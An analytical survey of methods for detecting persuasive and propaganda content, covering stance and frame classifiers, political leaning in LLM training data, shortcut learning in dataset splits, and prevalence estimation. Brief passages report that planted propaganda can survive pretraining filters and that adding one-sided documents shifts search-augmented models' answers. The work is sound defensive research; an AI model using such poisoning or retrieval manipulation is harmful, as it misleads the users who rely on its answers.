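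Among texts that took a stance, accuracy was 76% for difficulty below 0.45, 61% between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32% above 0.70. On easier texts, the models' errors tended to be wrongly labeling a text as opposed to its target, while on the hardest texts they tended to be answering "neither". In the 2016 data, the models answered "neither" for 68 of the 87 hardest tweets that opposed their target.

Niu and Zhang also tried 15 ways of helping a model with the hardest tweets, such as having it look things up on Wikipedia or having several copies debate. None beat the 58% accuracy of a plain prompt. The most capable model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models are probably better at inferring what a tweet implies. But some of these tweets may not contain enough information for any reader to be sure. Difficulty with implied meaning is a serious weakness in a persuasion detector, because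 a careful persuader would use insinuation.

Fine-tuned models have more trouble with new targets. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 2016 tweets. Its F1 was 0.71 on the targets in its training data but 0.20 on Donald Trump, a target it hadn't been trained on. Extra training on political news before fine-tuning raised the Trump score to 0.35 at best.

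Prompted models don't need examples of each target, but they can rely on stereotypes. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* that older models wrongly associated simple language with support for marijuana. A campaign's plain leaflet and its technical report could therefore get different stance labels even if they make the same argument.

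### Framing and topic

The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the most widely used definition of framing in 1993. In his account, to frame something is to select some of its aspects and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the right or what to do about it.

To detect frames automatically, researchers need a list of frames that works for many issues. The Media Frames Corpus, from 2015, labels American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage using 15 categories, including economics, morality, fairness, crime, health and "other". In a SemEval-2023 competition task, teams had to identify every frame in an article, using a similar list of 14 frames.

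A frame is different from a topic. These six invented sentences all have the same topic, the incinerator, but they use three frames:

| Frame | For the incinerator | Against the incinerator |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | "It would save the town £2 million a year in landfill fees." | "It would tie the town to a £2 million annual bill for 30 years." |
| Health | "It would replace a landfill that has contaminated two wells." | "It would release fine particles half a mile from a school." |
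| Fairness | "Other towns have taken our rubbish for decades, and now it's our turn." | "We would breathe the smoke from other towns' rubbish." |

Either side can use each frame, so detecting the health frame doesn't reveal the writer's stance. But discussing only health is still a choice that matters to readers, because the main arguments for the plant may be economic.

The Sheffield browser tool also has a framing classifier, with nine frames. Milner and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.60 and a micro F1 of 0.62 over nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. The same tool's macro F1 for persuasion techniques is only 0.24. Framing probably scores higher because there are fewer frames than techniques and because frames often come with obvious vocabulary, such as "court" or "hospital".

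That vocabulary can also cause a classifier to choose the wrong frame. An article about a hospital's debts has health as its topic and economics as its frame, but the word "hospital" may lead the classifier to label the frame "health". The tool's interface adds to the confusion by showing frames under the heading "Topic", so a user could easily take "Health" to mean that the article is about health.

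### Political content in training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, first released in September 2025 and since revised, is the largest attempt to measure one-sidedness in language models' training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the data behind three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, keeping only English documents and leaving out code and mathematics.

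Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labeled each document as left, neutral or right. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one labeled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label. "Neutral" included everything without a clear leaning, from recipes to balanced political reporting.

| Data | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
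|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The labels reflect style as well as viewpoint, because the prompt asked the models to consider a document's partisan vocabulary and whether it acknowledged counterarguments, along with its policy positions. A calm paper that weighs both sides and recommends higher taxes might therefore be labeled neutral, while a rant with the same conclusion would be labeled left. The prompt also listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although it is the tax's legal name in the United States.

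To check the classifier on web documents, two annotators labeled the stances of 200 of them on eight policy issues as supporting, opposing or neutral. The researchers then converted these stances to left or right with a fixed table. Supporting environmental protection, the welfare state, an open foreign policy or a liberal society counts as left, while supporting free markets, spending cuts, law and order or limits on migration counts as right. Opposing any of these counts as the opposite side.

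The check used only documents whose stances all pointed the same way, 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning. This excluded mixed documents, such as a libertarian page that supports free markets and opposes police surveillance. The classifier found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. It also missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a separate test on news, so the audit may understate the share of left-leaning documents.

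The rate of false alarms is a bigger uncertainty. In the news test, the classifier assigned a political side to 14% of neutral articles. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier flagged only 6% of OLMo 3's main pre-training data. But the check on web documents included no neutral ones, so it couldn't measure this rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged even 2% of neutral pages, about a third of the flagged pages in that data would be mistakes.

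The researchers also traced pages to 94 of the most visited American news sites. They classed a site as left-leaning if an existing hand-labeled dataset labeled more of its articles left than right, ignoring neutral articles. Left-leaning sites supplied 1.34% of the documents in Falcon 2's data, and right-leaning sites supplied 0.22%. For OLMo 3's main pre-training data, the figures were 1.09% and 0.20%.

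I think the paper goes too far in presenting this as independent support, because the count covers only pages that the classifier had already labeled left or right. The list also has 74 left-leaning sites and only 20 right-leaning ones. If every site had supplied the same number of pages, 79% of them would have come from left-leaning sites, and the actual shares were 80% to 86%. This imbalance may fairly reflect which news sites Americans visit most, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the web.

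For individual policy issues, the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to detect stance and scored each dataset as (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing). In Falcon 2's data, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a score of 0.59. Across the eight issues, these scores correlated strongly with the models' own answers to political questions (0.88 on average). The correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers or show how many documents were written to persuade.

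### From one-sidedness to persuasion

The argument for using these detectors to find persuasion is roughly that a page with a clear stance or a single dominant frame is probably trying to persuade. Such a page has probably left out the case for the other side, and an author who leaves that out probably wants readers to agree.

A page may favour one side simply because the evidence does. A medical encyclopedia's article on smoking comes out against it, and nobody expects a section on the benefits. An author may also have innocent reasons for leaving things out, such as a word limit or a narrow assignment. Four invented pages show how stance and persuasion can come apart:

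| Page | Takes a stance on the incinerator | Tries to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| The Northfield Residents page | Yes | Yes |
| A gardening blog whose author mentions being against the incinerator, then returns to tomatoes | Yes | No |
| A campaigner's fact sheet that lists only the distance to the school, the operator's past fines and asthma figures from another town | No | Yes |
| The council's bin collection timetable | No | No |

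A filter that flags every page with a stance classifies the residents' page and the timetable correctly, but it wrongly flags the gardener's page and misses the fact sheet.

Switching to a topic filter would not help. Volf and Simko (2025) define political text by topic in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, although they note that a Wikipedia article can be about politics without supporting any side and that a classifier should ideally look for political opinion. They settled for topic because opinion is much harder to label. Their definition would include the fact sheet, but it would also include the minutes of every council meeting about the plant.

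Stance can still be useful as a first filter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are persuasive, and that 80% of the persuasive pages and 20% of the others take a stance. A perfect stance detector would flag 80 persuasive pages and 180 others, so its precision would be 31%, about three times the base rate. That is enough to help a human reviewer decide what to read, but not enough to justify deleting pages automatically.

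The fact sheet is harder to detect because its bias lies in the choice of facts. Chatterjee and Bauer also tested RoBERTa on BASIL, whose annotators marked facts that writers had included to sway readers. F1 was 0.45 for sentences with this kind of bias. The model missed 39% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of the other sentences. Some of these errors probably reflect disagreements among BASIL's annotators.

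### What a collection of articles can reveal

One-sided selection is easier to detect across many documents than in a single one. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four language models that search a collection of documents before answering. They added factually grounded documents that argued only one side of a controversial question, and all four models' answers shifted toward that side. Each document could have been honest advocacy. The manipulation lay in choosing which documents to add, which a detector cannot identify by analyzing one document at a time.

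One newspaper article about the health effects of an incinerator is weak evidence of persuasive intent, since ordinary coverage of an incinerator includes health. But suppose the Northfield Herald uses the health frame in 75% of its 200 articles on the plant, while another local paper uses it in 30% of 200 articles about the same events. That difference is much harder to explain by the needs of a particular story.

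Even a mediocre classifier could detect this gap. With a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it would find the health frame in 47.5% of the Herald's articles and 25% of the other paper's. Classification errors multiply the true gap by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 22.5. With 200 articles per paper, that is still well above the margin of error of about 9 points.

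This calculation assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates on both papers, which isn't always true. In Chatterjee and Bauer's experiments, one change in training reduced the share of biased wording that the model missed in The New York Times from 53% to 37%. The improvement for Fox News was less than half as large, so comparing the same articles from the two outlets could give different results depending on the model's training.

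A consistent frame also has explanations other than persuasion. A medical newsletter would write about the incinerator's health effects even if its editor had no opinion on the plant, and the Herald may just have a keen health reporter. Changes over time can help separate these explanations. If the Herald used the same mix of frames as its competitor until a rival waste company bought it, and then dropped every story about costs, that change would be much better evidence of intent than the wording of any single article.

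## Testing a detector on outlets, topics and writers it has not seen

A classifier can score almost perfectly on its test data and then fail on articles from a new website. This happens most easily when every article from an outlet has the same label. The classifier can then predict the label by recognising the site, which is usually easier than recognising persuasion.

Suppose someone trains a classifier on 500 pages from Northfield Residents, all labeled "persuasive", and 500 articles from the Northfield Herald, all labeled "not persuasive". Every Herald article opens with a reporter's byline, and the residents never use one. A classifier that learned only to look for a byline would label all 1,000 pages correctly. It would also get a perfect score on a random sample held back for testing, because those pages come from the same two sites. On other sites, it would label any lobbyist's column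 with a byline "not persuasive" and a council's bin timetable "persuasive" because it has no byline.

### What gives an outlet away

A classifier can still learn to recognize an outlet after bylines are deleted. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) removed author and outlet names from 34,737 news articles published by 73 outlets. They then fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to guess where each article came from. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common outlet.

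Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, looked for the clues that remain in a popular dataset of "real" and "fake" news. All the real articles come from Reuters, and all the fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Fake news isn't the same as propaganda, but the labels have the same weakness, because they follow the source. A simple word-based classifier reached an F1 of 0.99 on this dataset.

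Some of the clues were obvious. The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. Real and fake articles never shared a subject label, so the dataset's subject field identified the class perfectly. About 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. When Verma removed all three clues, F1 fell only to 0.98. Also removing the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.93. The classifier had been using house style, which is spread over too many words to delete. These included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports, and "video" and "featured image", which are common on blogs.

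### Ways to split the data

The remedy is to keep whole groups of articles out of the training data and test on those.

| Split | Test articles | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The same mix as the training articles | Very few |
| Outlet | From sites that are not in the training data | House style, bylines and page layout |
| Topic | On subjects that are not in the training data | Names and events that happen to go with one label |
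| Date | Later than all the training articles | People and events that were briefly in the news |
| Political side | From the side that is not in the training data | One side's vocabulary |
| Writer | By authors who are not in the training data | Personal habits, including those of a language model |

Baly and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy can depend on whether a detector was trained on articles from the outlets it is tested on. They trained BERT to label articles as left, center or right, and tested every version on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. Accuracy was 79.83% when the training data included other articles from those outlets, and 36.75% when it didn't. Always giving the most common label would have scored 41.67%. The experiment tested for political side rather than persuasive intent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 43-point drop is far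 too large to be random variation between runs.

Splitting by date is popular because it resembles real use, where a detector always classifies articles newer than its training data. In Verma's audit, this split revealed almost no weakness, because Reuters and the blogs kept the same styles from year to year. Splitting by topic lowered the simple classifier's F1 from 0.99 to 0.81, but most of this drop came from a lower base rate. Only 12% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46% in the random split, which reduced precision. With the base rates matched, F1 was 0.94.

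DistilBERT, a small transformer, did better than the simple classifier on the random split but far worse on new topics. It flagged about 80% of the test articles as fake, and its F1 was 0.26, or 0.69 with matched base rates. Verma attributes this to the stronger model learning the shortcut more thoroughly. That is plausible, but the audit tested only one transformer on one dataset, so it doesn't show that larger models generally do worse.

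DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation set, the articles used to choose between versions of a model during training. Those articles came from the same topics as the training data, so its developers would have had no warning from this score that it would do poorly on new topics. Anyone who holds out topics or outlets for the final test should therefore hold out separate ones for validation too.

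Splitting by web address can also leave near-copies of the same article in both training and test data. The 84 French sites in the pro-Russian campaign that Icard and colleagues studied reuse each other's sentences, so the whole campaign should go on one side of the split.

### Publisher labels and article labels in 2019

The largest early test of outlet-derived labels was a competition to detect hyperpartisan news. Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, define this as news so one-sided that it ignores opposing views or attacks them fiercely. They supplied one dataset of 754,000 articles, each labeled according to its publisher, and another of 1,273 articles that three people had each rated individually. Teams received 645 articles from the second dataset for training. No publisher appeared in both the training and test data, and half of each test set was hyperpartisan,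 so guessing would have scored 50%.

| | Labels by article | Labels by publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| Team that came first by article | 82.2% (1st) | 64.3% (8th) |
| Team that came first by publisher | 65.6% (27th) | 70.6% (1st) |

Forty-two teams took part in the test on article labels. The winners found no way to benefit from the hundreds of thousands of articles labeled by publisher, and trained only on the 645 labeled by hand. The organisers list five teams as training only on publisher labels, and the best of these scored 72.9% on this test.

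The scores for the two test sets aren't directly comparable, because a detector that classified every article correctly would still lose points on the publisher test whenever a hyperpartisan site ran a fair article. But the reversal in the rankings is hard to explain unless predicting the two kinds of label takes different skills.

Kiesel and colleagues suggest that publisher labels are wrong on the articles that would be most useful for training a classifier. When a calm report from a hyperpartisan site is correctly labeled as not hyperpartisan, a classifier can learn that the site's style isn't what makes an article hyperpartisan. A label based on the outlet marks the same report as hyperpartisan, which reinforces the classifier's reliance on the site's style.

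The opposite mistake, missing a persuasive article because it is on a respectable site, can be common too. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to judge whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a particular pro-Russian narrative. About 18% did. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of these, because many were on mainstream sites. Classifiers trained on the coders' labels reached an F1 of about 0.5, and the best of four prompted language models reached 0.73. Both did better than flagging every page, which would have scored 0.30. The smaller language models tended to flag pages that merely discussed a narrative.

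### Training a model to ignore the outlet

Baly and colleagues also tried to stop their model from learning the outlet in the first place. Their first method, adversarial training, attaches two classifiers to the same encoder, the part of the network that turns an article into numbers. One classifier predicts the article's political side, and the other predicts its outlet. Training then minimises

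total loss = (error on political side) − λ × (error on outlet)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder is rewarded when the outlet classifier fails, so it learns to produce numbers that predict the side but not the outlet. The weight λ sets how much the outlet classifier's failure counts, and 0.7 worked best. Accuracy on unseen outlets rose from 36.75% to 46.22%.

The second method uses groups of three articles. The first is an anchor. The second comes from a different outlet but has the same political side as the anchor, and the third comes from the same outlet but has a different side. If D is the distance between two articles' numbers and ε is a small margin, the loss for each group is

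max(D(anchor, same side) − D(anchor, same outlet) + ε, 0)

The loss is zero only when the anchor article is closer, by at least the margin, to the article that shares its side than to the one that shares its outlet. Accuracy rose to 51.41%, about 10 points better than always giving the most common answer.

Each group needs two articles from one outlet with different labels, so at least one of them must depart from its outlet's usual side. Only 1,080 articles in the dataset do. The researchers built 35,017 groups, so they must have used each of these exceptions more than 30 times on average. The improvement therefore depended on about a thousand articles of the kind Kiesel and colleagues thought most informative. If every label came from the outlet alone, there would be no exceptions and the method couldn't work.

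Completely hiding the outlet from a detector might also make it miss some persuasion. If one site uses appeals to fear in every article, those appeals help to identify the site, so adversarial training will push the encoder to discard them.

The largest gain in Baly and colleagues' paper came from adding outlet information back. Accuracy rose to 72% when they included a summary of how each outlet's Twitter followers describe themselves. Those descriptions alone scored 62.69%. This makes sense for predicting political side when 97% of articles share their outlet's label, but a persuasion detector built this way would mostly rate publishers again.

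### A 99.7% classifier and four new splits

Faye and colleagues' 2024 comparison of word-list scores with human judgements was described earlier. They also trained classifiers on a larger collection, whose English part has 3,219 articles from pro-Russian sites created after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and 1,004 articles from 11 mainstream outlets. On a random split, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model was right 99.7% of the time, and a much simpler method based on word counts was right 98.5% of the time.

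The researchers were suspicious of these scores and looked for stylistic cues that might explain them. In the French articles, the propaganda sites tended to write "Kiev" and the newspapers "Kyiv". The newspapers also named weekdays more often, as Reuters did in Verma's dataset. Their articles were longer and had more commas, question marks and quotation marks. The differences in punctuation were highly significant, but those in vagueness and opinion were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A model could do very well on this collection by learning spelling and punctuation, and it might then flag an old newspaper article that says "Kiev".

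The Associated Press supplied 520 of the 1,004 mainstream articles in the English collection, so a detector that recognised only that agency's style would identify more than half of them.

In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a more robust detector and test it on unfamiliar sources. Their hybrid model combines a simple numerical summary of an article's words with its genre, its topic and a count of 23 persuasion techniques. They compared it with a text-only version on four train-test splits. One split was random, and the "sources" split held out particular outlets. The "political" split used left-leaning mainstream outlets for training and right-leaning ones for testing. The "credibility" split used mainstream outlets with high credibility ratings for training and those with low ratings for testing. These last two splits still divided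 the propaganda at random.

This table gives accuracy and then F1 for propaganda, both in percent. The middle column is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Split | Text-only model | Always answering "propaganda" | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 78.08 / 87.50 |
| Sources | 20.54 / 0 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 88.37 |
| Political | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 69.86 / 81.66 |
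| Credibility | 20.54 / 0 | 79.45 / 88.54 | 79.45 / 86.95 |

The text-only model has only two pairs of scores, and both are what a model would get by giving the same answer to every article. An F1 of 0 means that it found no propaganda at all, so its 20.54% accuracy must come entirely from reliable articles. For the other pair, let T be the share of test articles that the model correctly called propaganda and E the share it got wrong. Then

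F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

With E = 20.55% and F1 = 88.54%, T is 79.4%. That accounts for all of the model's correct answers, so it didn't recognise any reliable articles. The two accuracies add up to 100%, apart from rounding. These results are all consistent with about 79.45% of each test set being propaganda and the model always answering "propaganda" on two splits and "reliable" on the other two.

On either measure, no model in the paper's results beats a program that always answers "propaganda", and the paper doesn't mention this. It describes the hybrid model as the most robust, citing its average F1 of 86.12% and low variance across the splits. Always answering "propaganda" would give an average F1 of 88.54%, with no variance.

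All the published scores fit a test set of 58 propaganda articles and 15 reliable ones, although a tenth of the collection would be about 420 articles. If those counts are right, the hybrid model recognised one of the 15 reliable articles on the random split, one on the sources split, two on the political split and eight on the credibility split. Only the credibility result is much better than labelling every article propaganda, and even there the model wrongly flagged seven of the 15 reliable articles.

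The text-only model learned nothing on the random split, even though word counts had been enough for 98.5% accuracy on a random split of the same collection. This suggests that something went wrong in training. One possible cause is the stopping rule, which ended training after 20 rounds without a better F1 on the validation set. A model that starts by labeling everything propaganda already has a high F1, and one that starts by labeling everything reliable may stay at an F1 of 0 for 20 rounds. In either case, training could end before the model had learned to separate the classes.

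So the results don't show whether persuasion techniques help a detector work on new outlets. The experiment also didn't include RoBERTa, so it is still unknown how the 99.7% model would do on the new splits.

### Baselines that would have caught this

If p is the share of propaganda in the test set, a detector that always answers "propaganda" has an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). Its F1 is 18% when a tenth of the articles are propaganda, 67% when half are, and 88.5% in the experiment above.

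Balanced accuracy averages the share of propaganda that the detector flags and the share of reliable articles that it passes. A detector that gives every article the same answer scores 100% on one share and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%, and no separate comparison is needed to spot it. On the counts above, the hybrid model scores about 52%, 52%, 49% and 70%.

Constant answers catch a detector that has learned nothing, but not one that has learned the outlet. For that, Verma recommends a few other cheap checks:

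- Train a classifier on the metadata alone, such as the subject field, without the article text.
- Train on 1% or 2% of the data. In the Reuters dataset, 543 articles were enough for an F1 of 0.93, which suggests that the task was mostly recognising a style.
- Report how many test articles also appear in the training data.

Testing on a completely different collection also helps. Verma trained three models on the Reuters dataset and tested them on 1,267 short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. None did better than labelling every statement "real", which was right 56% of the time. The statements differed from the training texts in both length and source, so the test can't show which difference caused the poor results. A fairer test for a propaganda detector would use full articles from new outlets.

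### Mistaking machine writing for propaganda

Language models now write some propaganda, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that planted text can survive the standard filters model builders apply to training data. A detector therefore needs examples of machine-written propaganda. But if all the propaganda in the detector's training data is machine-written and all the ordinary news is written by people, it may only learn to recognise machine writing.

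The French campaign in *Propaganda Forensics* would make this kind of dataset. Besides the checklist described earlier, the researchers found traces of the language model on 50 of the 84 sites. 115 articles contained comments on the model's instructions or source text, 81 contained claims to be an expert or to have another identity, and 42 switched into English. These 238 articles are 9% of the campaign's total. The count is approximate because another language model searched for the traces and nobody checked its results against human labels.

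A detector can learn such traces as easily as "(Reuters)", and deleting them would still leave the model's style. The researchers tested for that style by asking seven language models to rewrite articles from both groups, since a model should change machine-written text less than human-written text. Five changed the campaign's articles less, one showed no clear difference, and one changed them more. A detector that relies on machine style may therefore work on one model's writing and fail on another's.

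Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups differ in authorship, intent and outlet all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The experiment in *When Agents Persuade* comes closer to doing so, because language models wrote both the propaganda and the ordinary articles. The detector labelled most of the ordinary articles correctly, so it didn't treat all machine writing as propaganda. But its training articles dated from 2019 or earlier and were presumably written by people, so, unlike a detector trained on the French campaign, it had little chance to learn to treat machine writing as a sign of propaganda.

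To find out whether a detector has learned to recognize machine authorship instead of propaganda, a tester would need four groups of articles on the same topics: propaganda by people, propaganda by language models, ordinary news by people and ordinary news by language models. The most useful comparison is between the two ordinary groups. If the detector flags 5% of the ordinary articles written by people and 40% of those written by a model, it is partly detecting authorship, and it would wrongly flag many plain summaries of council meetings that a press officer wrote with a chatbot. Adding machine-written ordinary news to the training data should make the detector rely less on authorship, provided that the articles come from several models and the tester keeps at least one other model for the final test.

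## Running a detector over a whole corpus and deciding what to do with the flagged pages

Most test sets contain far more persuasion than the web does, so a detector's precision is usually lower on a real corpus than in tests. Suppose that 0.2% of a million pages are persuasive, which is roughly the share that Li and colleagues found for state media among English web pages from 2025. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1,800 of the 2,000 persuasive pages and 9,980 of the 998,000 others, so only 15% of the 11,780 flagged pages are persuasive. If 10% of the pages were persuasive, the same detector would flag 90,000 persuasive pages and 9,000 others, for a precision of 91%.

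When violations are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can be too high. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates how much of what its users see breaks its rules. They point out that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Missed violations distort the estimate less, because a detector that misses a tenth of them lowers the total by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its LLM prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

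### Working back to the true share

In the first example, the flagged share is almost six times the true share. Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this, because the flagged pages are a mixture of correct flags and false ones:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

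true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which returns 0.2%. But the formula is only as good as the error rates that go into it. This table shows what happens if the real false-positive rate is 1% and someone assumes a slightly different one:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate when the true share is 0.2% | Estimate when the true share is 10% |
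|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.42% | 10.2% |
| 1.0% | 0.20% | 10.0% |
| 1.2% | −0.02% | 9.8% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate hardly affects the estimate for the common class, but it either doubles the estimate for the rare class or makes it negative. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 labeled ordinary pages. Estimating the rare class's share to within a quarter of its value would take about 190,000.

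The formula is also unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With 30% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, the last step divides by their difference, 0.1, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by ten.

Two studies of police records show where correction works. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model marked 29.4% of 2,977 British incident logs as showing some evidence of mental ill health. Correcting for errors that human reviewers had found lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 19.4% to 26.7%, which is precise enough to be useful. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) concerns mentions of pregnancy in crash reports. These appear in only about one report in a thousand, so a corrected count over all reports would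 be meaningless. The researchers therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first search, 78% of which were real cases.

The same idea works for persuasion. A researcher can label a random sample of flagged pages instead of measuring the false-positive rate on ordinary ones. In the example, a sample of 500 flagged pages would contain about 76 persuasive ones, which puts precision at 15% with a margin of about 3 points. Multiplying that by the 11,780 flagged pages gives about 1,800 persuasive pages, and the true number is almost certainly between 1,400 and 2,200. These 500 labels are more useful than 9,500 labels on ordinary pages would be, though the researcher still has to add the persuasive pages that the detector missed.

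### The 1% figure for Moltbook

In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 673,127 posts they exported in March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The model classified each post separately as political or not and as propaganda or not. It labeled 2.5% of posts political and 6.3% propaganda. The researchers counted the 7,012 posts (1.0%) with both labels as political propaganda.

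Two experts independently labeled 800 posts to validate the model's labels. Half were a mix of posts that the model had called political and non-political, and half were a mix of propaganda and non-propaganda. The model's agreement with the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71. The range in the abstract, 0.64 to 0.74, also includes the two experts' agreement with each other on what is political, which was 0.74.

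You can't tell from a kappa how many of the disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses, and the paper doesn't report precision, recall or a false-positive rate. Suppose the model flagged half of the 400 posts in the propaganda sample. A kappa of 0.64 then means the model and the expert disagreed on 72 posts. If all 72 were false alarms, 36% of the model's propaganda labels were wrong, and the true share of propaganda on Moltbook is about 4%. If all 72 were misses, the expert found propaganda in 36% of the posts the model didn't flag, and the true share is about 40%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the estimated share is very sensitive to misses. If only 10 of the 72 were misses, the true share would be about 9%.

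The researchers didn't validate the combined label separately, so the uncertainty about the 1% is of a similar kind. Here is the corrected share for three possible false-positive rates, assuming 80% recall:

| False-positive rate for political propaganda | True share of posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.18% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 0.68% | 52% |
| 1.0% | 0.05% | 4% |

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues correct an estimate when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. For Moltbook, that threshold would be a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

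The rate may well be low, because the model would have to misclassify a post twice to flag one that is neither political nor propaganda, and the prompts said to answer no in ambiguous cases. So 1% may be the right order of magnitude, and it could even be too low. But having the experts label 300 of the 7,012 posts would be more convincing than this reasoning. It would take little work and would measure the precision to within about 6 points.

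An even quicker check would be to read a few posts by each of the ten agents that wrote 24% of the flagged posts, or about 1,700. Some agents posted nearly the same text again and again, so if the model misjudges one of the ten, it probably makes the same mistake hundreds of times. Someone could do this reading in an afternoon and find out whether the model was right to flag these posts.

### Running cheap checks first

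A large language model would probably make fewer mistakes than a small classifier, but running one on billions of pages takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs checks that need little compute on every page and passes only the suspicious pages to the next stage, which uses more compute per page.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The 91.58% of documents with fewer than two terms from a word list passed the first stage, and a small classifier checked the rest. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter language model.

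They also trained models on data filtered with the word list alone. Without any filter, the model averaged 39.7% on tests of the unwanted biology. The word list alone lowered this to 29.9%, and the cascade lowered it to 30.5%. The average score on general knowledge was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the word list and 57.4% with the cascade. With only one training run per setting, differences of a point or two may be chance, but adding the classifier apparently weakened the filter very little.

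Dangerous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, which persuasion lacks. A list that required two loaded words would clear the Northfield Residents page at once, and no later stage could bring it back. For persuasion, rules are more useful for clearing pages that are obviously harmless, such as timetables, product listings and computer code. Here is an invented cascade for the corpus in which 0.2% of pages are persuasive:

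| After this stage | Persuasive pages left | Other pages left | Share persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 998,000 | 0.2% |
| Rules that clear harmless page types | 1,980 | 499,000 | 0.4% |
| Small classifier (95% recall, 10% false positives) | 1,881 | 49,900 | 3.6% |
| Language model (95% recall, 2% false positives) | 1,787 | 998 | 64% |

The language model runs on only 5% of the corpus, and neither classifier has to be very accurate. The cascade's recall is 89%, slightly below the single detector's, but its precision is 64% instead of 15%. People can label 300 of the final 2,785 pages to check the precision to within about 5 percentage points.

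In practice the precision would probably be lower. The 2% false-positive rate has to hold for pages that the small classifier has already wrongly flagged, and these are harder than average to classify. Both stages might well flag a court report full of angry quotations, for example. The rate should therefore be measured on a sample of pages that the small classifier flagged.

### Checking the pages that the detector passed

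Recall is harder to measure than precision because missed pages are rare. The single detector in the first example leaves 200 persuasive pages among 988,220 unflagged ones. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged pages would contain about one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Finding none would only rule out recall below about 75%.

If a detector flags almost nothing in a corpus, the corpus may still contain persuasive text that it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker for AI agents that handle transactions. The checker caught roughly a fifth of the known types of failure and reported no failures in one batch. No formula can recover the true number of failures from a count of zero by such a checker.

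A better method is to sample suspicious pages more often and then correct for the oversampling. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, which gives even items with very low scores some chance. Each selected item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance, so a page with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten pages. Sampling this way made violations 6 to 11 times as common among the selected items, so people or models can learn more from the same number of labels.

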